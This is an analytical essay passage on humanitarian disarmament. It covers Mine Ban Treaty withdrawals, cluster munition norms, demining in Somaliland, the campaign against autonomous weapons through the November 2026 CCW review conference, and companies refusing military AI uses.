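The exits support the opponents' argument, because these countries gave up mines when a Russian attack seemed unlikely and wanted them back when it seemed possible. Protests from at least 22 member states, the UN secretary-general and more than 100 Nobel laureates did not change their minds. Ukraine is an even harder case for the treaty's supporters. A member at war cannot complete a withdrawal until the fighting ends, so Ukraine told the UN that it was suspending the treaty instead, which the rules do not allow. Landmine Monitor, the campaign's annual report, found that Ukraine has been using anti-personnel mines. Ukraine is still a member, and the treaty was meant to cover this kind of war.

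Still, membership continued to affect these countries after they left. They had destroyed their stocks, and Finland, Lithuania and Poland now plan to produce mines again. Supporters can argue that the treaty delayed their return to using mines. Groves and Bromund would presumably call that delay a danger to those countries.

### A weakened norm or a local response to Russia

If the withdrawals are only a response to Russia, only countries that fear Russia should leave, and members elsewhere should stay and follow the rules. If the norm itself is weakening, there should be signs of it far from Russia, such as states with other enemies leaving, countries resuming production, or governments openly using weapons they once denied using.

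Withdrawals from the Mine Ban Treaty so far suggest a local response. All the states that have left are on or near Russia's borders, though Norway, which borders Russia, has stayed. So has Belarus, which destroyed 3.4 million mines and has never signalled any intention to withdraw, according to Ivanova (2026). But Belarus is Russia's ally, so it does not face the threat that its neighbours fear. Lebanon's decision to join is stronger evidence, because Lebanon has fought repeated wars with Israel, which has not joined.

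The conduct of states outside the treaties is more worrying. Thailand used cluster munitions against Cambodia in 2025, and Iran used them repeatedly against Israel in 2026. Mines Action Canada lists evidence of new production in nine countries, including China, India and South Korea, where fear of a Russian invasion is unlikely to explain it. In a working paper for their 2026 review conference, members of the Convention on Cluster Munitions (2026) acknowledged that the withdrawal, new transfers and new use challenge its norms.

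Governments outside the treaty also used cluster munitions in Syria and Yemen in the 2010s, so new use alone does not show that the norm has declined. A change in the same country's behaviour is stronger evidence. The United States went from abstaining on the UN resolution to opposing it, and Israel resumed production after announcing in 2020 that its last known manufacturer had stopped. Denials are another possible sign, but the evidence from them is mixed so far. Particle News mentions that after the border clash with Cambodia, Thailand acknowledged using cluster munitions, whereas Russia denied using them in its 2008 war with Georgia. But Georgia admitted its own use soon after that war, so open admission is not new. If admission became usual, that would suggest that governments no longer expect serious consequences for using the weapon.

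On balance, the norm seems to be holding among most members but weakening among powerful non-members. This counts against the theory of stigma, which held that stigma would restrain non-members. If a country that does not fear Russia left, that would be strong evidence of a wider decline. Finland or the Baltic states rejoining after the war would be strong evidence against one.

### Mine clearance in a country that officially does not exist

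The criticism that humanitarian disarmament is depoliticising is partly about what happens after a treaty. Aid agencies that clear mines usually present the work as neutral and technical. In chapter 6 of the book, *The politics of non-recognition*, Njeri (2019) examines a UN-led programme in Somaliland that took this approach. The UN wanted to strengthen national institutions and give them ownership of the work, but Njeri argues that avoiding politics may have undermined that aim.

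If the UN treats Somaliland's officials as a national government, it sides with them against Somalia, which claims the territory, but if it works around them, it weakens the institutions it hopes to build. Neither choice is neutral, and calling the programme apolitical only makes the choice harder to discuss.

In her doctoral thesis, *A Minefield of Possibilities*, Njeri (2015) had studied the programme at greater length, using interviews, documents and observation. Local deminers and a private company, Rimfire, began clearing mines soon after the war, before the UN took the lead. Njeri describes mine clearance, both in Somaliland and globally, as led from outside, built on standard formulas and inattentive to local conditions, and argues that it therefore failed to secure local ownership. Somaliland's lack of recognition made the problem worse by limiting its government's role, its sources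 of funding and its ability to hold foreign organisations to account.

The UN's defenders could reply that neutrality keeps deminers safe and gives them access, and that a programme which seemed to endorse Somaliland's independence might have lost Somalia's cooperation. Somaliland is also an unusual case. Thirty-two members of the Mine Ban Treaty, all recognised states, have cleared every known minefield on their territory, according to Global Rift's *The Ottawa Treaty at 29* (2026). Njeri herself thinks clearance can help build peace and does not want it to stop, and she criticises other scholars of peacebuilding for applying one standard critique everywhere. Her study is a good argument for designing aid around local politics, but it has little bearing on whether to ban the weapon.

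### Does banning some weapons excuse the others?

Neil Cooper worries that singling out a few weapons makes the rest look respectable, and this concern applies to the bans themselves. The history of cluster munitions partly supports him. In 2003 American newspapers described a new Textron cluster bomb as "civilian friendly" and "more humane", so humanitarian concern had already become a way to sell such weapons. The treaty banning cluster munitions also exempts some advanced weapons, which favours countries that can afford them. Groves and Bromund, whose politics are very different from Cooper's, also expected armies to replace banned weapons with other destructive ones.

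Petrova (2018), in *Weapons prohibitions through immanent critique*, defends the campaigners. Immanent critique means judging an institution by standards it already claims to accept. Armed forces said they obeyed the laws of war and protected civilians, so campaigners asked them to prove it for particular weapons. Petrova argues that this moved decisions about the use of force out of closed meetings of commanders and diplomats and into public debate. She concedes that the campaigners did not fundamentally challenge the laws of war. But she rejects both the view that only militarily useless weapons get banned and the view that the bans make war and American dominance look legitimate. In her account, the treaties restrained American policy and undermined its legitimacy.

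Petrova is persuasive about the debate. Governments in Dublin had to explain what their weapons would do to civilians, which made the subject more political. Her claim about American restraint has held up less well, for the same reasons as Benjamin-Britton's.

Cooper's claim is hard to test because doing so would require evidence of whether governments or the public tolerated ordinary bombs more easily after the bans. The campaigners' later work gives some reason to doubt it. Many of the same groups went on to campaign against the bombing of towns with ordinary explosive weapons, so they had not come to accept the weapons that the bans left out. In 2022 more than 80 governments endorsed a non-binding political declaration on the subject.

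### One weapon at a time

A ban on a single weapon leaves a country's enemies with all their other weapons. In the book's chapter 7, *The Relationship between Humanitarian Disarmament and General and Complete Disarmament*, Plesch and Miletic (2019) accept that humanitarian disarmament now focuses on single weapons, but argue that it did not always. The slaughter of the two world wars, mostly with conventional weapons, gave people humanitarian reasons to demand cuts in all armed forces. Governments tried and failed to negotiate such cuts at the League of Nations disarmament conference of 1932–33. General and complete disarmament later became a UN aim.

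Plesch and Miletic believe that this older aim and today's campaigns can reinforce each other if they operate within the same framework. Single-weapon campaigns produce the treaties, trained diplomats and public interest that general disarmament lacks. General disarmament could address the problem that drove Finland and the Baltic states out of the Mine Ban Treaty. They had given up a defensive weapon while Russia kept its mines, tanks and artillery. A treaty that reduced both sides' forces together under inspection would not have left them so exposed.

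General disarmament, however, needs the consent of the same powers that refuse to give up even one type of weapon. The League of Nations' disarmament conference, which opened in 1932, failed to reach an agreement. The narrower 1925 Geneva Protocol, which bans the use of poison gas in war, is still in force, although states have violated it. Critics are right that the humanitarian approach is piecemeal, but they would need to show that a broader approach could get an agreement, and none has come close since 1932.

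## Whether the approach can restrict autonomous weapons

Academics started the campaign against autonomous weapons, before there were any victims for aid agencies to treat. In 2009 a few scholars, including the roboticist Noel Sharkey and the physicist Jürgen Altmann, founded the International Committee for Robot Arms Control (ICRAC). In its early years it was little known outside universities and mostly addressed other experts. Then Human Rights Watch took up the issue, and a coalition of organisations launched the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots in 2013. Members of the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW) began discussing the weapons the next year.

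### How a group of scholars became campaigners

In chapter 2, Bolton and Mitchell describe ICRAC's move from academic obscurity to the centre of this campaign. They argue that the academic and political debates about autonomous weapons shaped each other, and they reject the idea that researchers work apart from politics, establishing facts on which governments then act. ICRAC's scholars persuaded diplomats to address their concerns, and working with diplomats changed ICRAC.

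The definition of an autonomous weapon is an example of this mutual influence. Rosert and Sauer (2020) recount in *How (not) to stop the killer robots* that the international debate moved from philosophical questions about thought and free will to the practical test of whether a human intervenes. This test came from the US Defense Department, and the campaign and the Red Cross later adopted it, even though the US government does not want a ban.

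Bolton and Mitchell call the effect on ICRAC "gentrification". They mean that a scholarly collective, which cared about how it worked as well as what it achieved, became a more conventional campaign organisation. Such a change probably makes a group more useful to diplomats but less free to express its doubts. Bolton has spoken for ICRAC at the UN, so he is partly describing his own side, but his choice of word suggests he has some criticism of the change.

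Rosert and Sauer say that governments almost unanimously credit civil society with bringing autonomous weapons into UN arms control talks. This is good evidence that a few experts can put a weapon on the diplomatic agenda. Getting a treaty is harder, and Rosert and Sauer thought the campaign was using the wrong strategy to get one. Their criticism is friendly, since Sauer is a member of ICRAC.

### Why the landmine campaign may be a poor model

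Rosert and Sauer compared the campaign with two that succeeded, against landmines and blinding laser weapons. CCW members banned the lasers in 1995, before armies were using them regularly. This was the only time the CCW had completely banned a weapon. The table shows how the three cases differed in the issue, the people and governments involved, and the forum.

| | Blinding lasers | Landmines | Autonomous weapons in 2020 |
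|---|---|---|---|
| Issue | A single injury that everyone can imagine and dreads | Photographs of victims and data from field hospitals | No typical injury and no clear category of weapon |
| Actors | Sweden, France and the Red Cross led, and the United States changed sides | More than 1,000 organisations, with Canada leading the governments | 160 organisations and 30 supportive states, but no leading government |
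| Institution | CCW, by consensus | Stand-alone process with two-thirds voting | CCW, by consensus |

"Global Activism and Humanitarian Disarmament" has few complaints about the campaign's outreach, expertise or coalition-building, but criticizes it for copying its message from earlier campaigns. Landmine campaigners said that mines could not distinguish soldiers from civilians, which would always be true of a device that explodes underfoot. Opponents of autonomous weapons made the same argument about software, which might get better at telling them apart. The phrase "killer robots" attracted attention but also made the problem sound like science fiction, which let opponents of a ban call the talks premature.

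The laser ban shows that the CCW can ban a weapon in advance if a major power drops its opposition. The Red Cross held four expert meetings between 1989 and 1991 and relied on persuading governments instead of shaming them. The United States went from opposing a ban to leading support for one, and it got the narrow version it wanted, which covers only lasers designed to cause permanent blindness.

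Rosert and Sauer recommended three changes. Campaigners should argue mainly from human dignity, because letting a machine decide to kill someone treats that person as an object, however accurate the machine is. They should ask for a legal duty to keep weapons under human control instead of a ban on a category that nobody can define. And they should try to get the CCW to vote, since it decides by consensus out of tradition and the convention does not require it. In 2020 Rosert and Sauer thought too few governments supported a treaty for the campaign to succeed outside the CCW.

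Horowitz and Macdonald (2017), in *Will Killer Robots Be Banned?*, also warned against expecting a repeat of the landmine ban. The new campaign, they noted, shared some of the earlier one's leaders, including Jody Williams, and used similar methods. But they expected a ban to be harder to get because governments disagreed about how to define autonomous weapons, and because the weapons had caused no casualties yet and might prove very useful.

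### What makes these weapons different

Landmine campaigners could show governments people who had lost their legs. Autonomous weapons had no known victims when the campaign against them began, and they leave no distinctive wound, because a bomb does the same damage whether a person or a program chose the target. Campaigners reply that governments should not wait for casualties, and they can point to the ban on blinding lasers as a precedent. Horowitz and Macdonald answer that autonomous weapons are a much broader category.

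This difference has shrunk since 2020. According to activists cited in KSL's *Nations agree to extend talks on AI killer robots*, armies in a few conflicts have already used drones that can strike independently, though not widely. But the evidence is harder to gather than it was for cluster munitions, whose unexploded bomblets anyone could photograph on the ground. Many AI systems now in use only help a human operator find targets, as Edwards (2026) points out in *US will say "no" to global ban on killer robots*, and a drone's wreckage may not show whether a human or the machine made the final choice.

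Autonomy is also a function that engineers can add to almost any drone, ship or missile. A soldier might steer a drone for most of its flight and let the software take over for the attack. Rosert and Sauer think this makes it hard to create a stigma, which depends on a clear line between acceptable and unacceptable weapons. The campaign's usual answer is to require "meaningful human control". Horowitz and Macdonald objected that governments would then argue about the word "meaningful".

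Campaigners have since made their demands more specific. In 2025 Human Rights Watch called for a treaty to prohibit autonomous weapons that target people or operate without meaningful human control, and to regulate other autonomous systems. According to Edwards, Volker Türk, the UN human rights chief, also wants to prohibit systems that humans cannot adequately understand, predict or control. A rule against targeting people seems the most workable of these, because it is easier to apply than a general standard of control and would let navies keep automatic defences against incoming missiles.

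Horowitz and Macdonald thought expected military value might be the most important difference. Efforts to ban landmines met fairly weak resistance, they argued, because by the 1990s newer technology could do the same job. Autonomous weapons might defend against swarms of missiles, react faster than any human operator and keep working when an enemy jams the radio link.

Rosert and Sauer, by contrast, argue that armies regarded landmines as indispensable until campaigners publicised studies showing that mines had little effect on the outcome of wars. If so, a campaign can change what governments believe about a weapon's value. Critics of autonomous weapons have tried to do this by warning that the weapons could start arms races, make crises less stable and make it easier to go to war. The Red Cross stresses that these weapons can be unpredictable, which ought to worry commanders too. But that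 argument will weaken if the weapons become more reliable, and the Pentagon still set up an Autonomous Warfare Command in October 2026, according to Stanciuc's *‘You cannot hold a machine accountable’* (2026).

The last difference is that autonomous weapons are harder to inspect. Officials can count cluster bombs and watch an army destroy them, but an autonomous drone may look exactly like a remotely piloted one, and the army could also change the software after the inspectors leave. In 2013 Altmann and the physicist Mark Gubrud, writing for ICRAC, proposed that armed forces keep secure records of each attack so that investigators could later check whether a person had made the decision. These records would help investigators examine a suspicious attack if the country cooperated, but they would not reveal software it was keeping in reserve for a major war.

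Campaigners can fairly reply that members of the cluster munitions treaty have kept their promises, although opponents called it unverifiable. But a member that used cluster munitions would probably leave bomblets behind. A country that secretly removed human control from its drones would be less likely to be caught.

### The November 2026 conference

António Guterres, the UN secretary-general, had set 2026 as the deadline for starting negotiations on a treaty. The CCW's expert group had been drafting possible elements of an agreement but had not settled whether it would be binding. In September 2025 Brazil said on behalf of 42 countries that the draft was a sufficient basis for negotiations. More than 70 states took that view a year later, according to Automated Decision Research's *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026).

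Seven countries (Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama) then proposed that the CCW's review conference, which opened in Geneva on 16 November 2026, should launch negotiations. Halfway through the week, the Stop Killer Robots campaign counted 98 states in favour of a binding agreement (*98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*). The count seems reliable, because a Reuters report in The Jerusalem Post also gives a figure of around 100 (*States agree to UN talks aiming to regulate 'killer robots' by 2028*).

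Russia objected to the agenda on the first day and blocked formal negotiations all week. It also kept out observers, including the European Union. Stanciuc reports that the other delegations continued the talks informally to get around its veto.

The United States proposed five more years of expert talks on a non-binding agreement. In a working paper, it argued that the laws of war already cover autonomous weapons, and that governments could adopt voluntary rules sooner than a treaty and update them more easily as technology changed. It also argued that a treaty would create separate legal regimes, since it would bind only the countries that ratified it. The United States added that nobody had established that these weapons were inherently indiscriminate, and that autonomous functions could "reduce the risks to civilians" (quoted in Edwards).

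The American argument about speed has some merit, because CCW members have discussed the subject since 2014 without agreeing on a treaty. But five more years of talks would not have been quick either, and the United States could have offered voluntary limits in the meantime. Rosert and Sauer had warned campaigners about the American argument about civilians. A government can promise better technology in response to the charge that these weapons are indiscriminate, but that promise does not answer the argument that they violate human dignity.

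Like Russia and the United States, Britain, South Korea, Japan, Turkey and Israel resisted binding rules, according to EU diplomats. France wanted a document with binding and non-binding parts. Germany supported an "international instrument" but not a binding protocol, although German coalition agreements had called for a ban since 2013. According to Stanciuc, Ireland, Brazil, Belgium and Austria softened their positions in the final hours because they feared leaving with nothing.

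Negotiators announced that the CCW's 128 parties would "elaborate" an instrument over the next two years. The conference president, the Swiss diplomat Julien Thöni, explained that some countries had rejected the word "negotiate". He said the work should establish which weapons humanitarian law forbids and which ones states may regulate, according to The New Indian Express's *Countries open path towards 'killer robots' pact* (2026). The campaign called the result "a watered-down mandate" with no clear path to a binding treaty, but a diplomat who attended told Reuters that a binding protocol "remains a possibility".

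The campaign's description seems fair. The expert group's 2023 mandate was already to formulate "elements of an instrument", so the new decision moves the talks forward only slightly, though it does require the experts to report in 2028.

### Which obstacles mattered

The sceptics were right that a ban would be hard to get, but events have not supported all their reasons. In 2020 Rosert and Sauer counted 30 CCW members in favour of a ban. In 2026, 98 states supported a binding agreement of some kind, which is a looser demand, but the growth is still impressive. It happened without an agreed definition or famous victims, so most governments did not need either one to support a treaty.

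The opposition came largely from countries that have the technology or strong armed forces, as Horowitz and Macdonald would have expected. The consensus rule was also an obstacle, because the supporters would probably have won a majority vote. It is hard to say which obstacle was greater, since a treaty adopted over the objections of Russia and the United States would not have bound either of them.

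A process outside the CCW now looks more feasible than it did in 2020. Rosert and Sauer suggested that a new norm needs the support of about a third of all states, or roughly 65, before it spreads quickly, and the campaign now has more than that. When Norway took cluster munitions out of the CCW, only 25 states had backed a declaration calling for a treaty. Rosert and Sauer also said that developing countries active in disarmament had failed to form a coalition with Western ones, but the seven sponsors of the November proposal include both. Austria hosted an international conference on autonomous weapons in 2024, though it has not yet taken on the role that Canada and Norway had in the earlier campaigns.

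The UN General Assembly, which launched the talks on the nuclear ban, is another possible route. Stop Killer Robots' *163 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons* shows broad interest there, but a vote for a resolution does not commit a government to a treaty. Edwards reports that before the Geneva conference, Anna Hehir of the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on risks from AI, urged states to use every mechanism "within and beyond" the CCW. The November decision keeps the formal work in the CCW until 2028, and the 42 countries that Brazil spoke for had asked for negotiations within the CCW. Supporters who want to leave the CCW will have to persuade some of these governments not to wait for the experts' report.

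### Refusing to build the weapons

ICRAC's history suggests a way to restrict these weapons without a treaty, because armed forces need help from the kind of experts who founded it, and those experts could refuse. Campaigners have long sought support from engineers and technology workers, and tens of thousands of experts and public figures have signed open letters against autonomous weapons. In February 2026 the AI company Anthropic refused a Pentagon demand to allow any lawful use of its Claude models. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote in a public statement that the company would not let the Pentagon use them for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons. He objected to their use in such weapons because current AI was too unreliable, but he did not call for a ban and accepted that the weapons might one day be important for national defence. President Trump then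 told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, and its competitor OpenAI announced an agreement with the Pentagon. A company can also easily change its mind. Google promised in 2018, after protests by its employees, not to develop AI for weapons, but dropped the promise in February 2025, whereas a state must give at least six months' notice to leave the Mine Ban Treaty.
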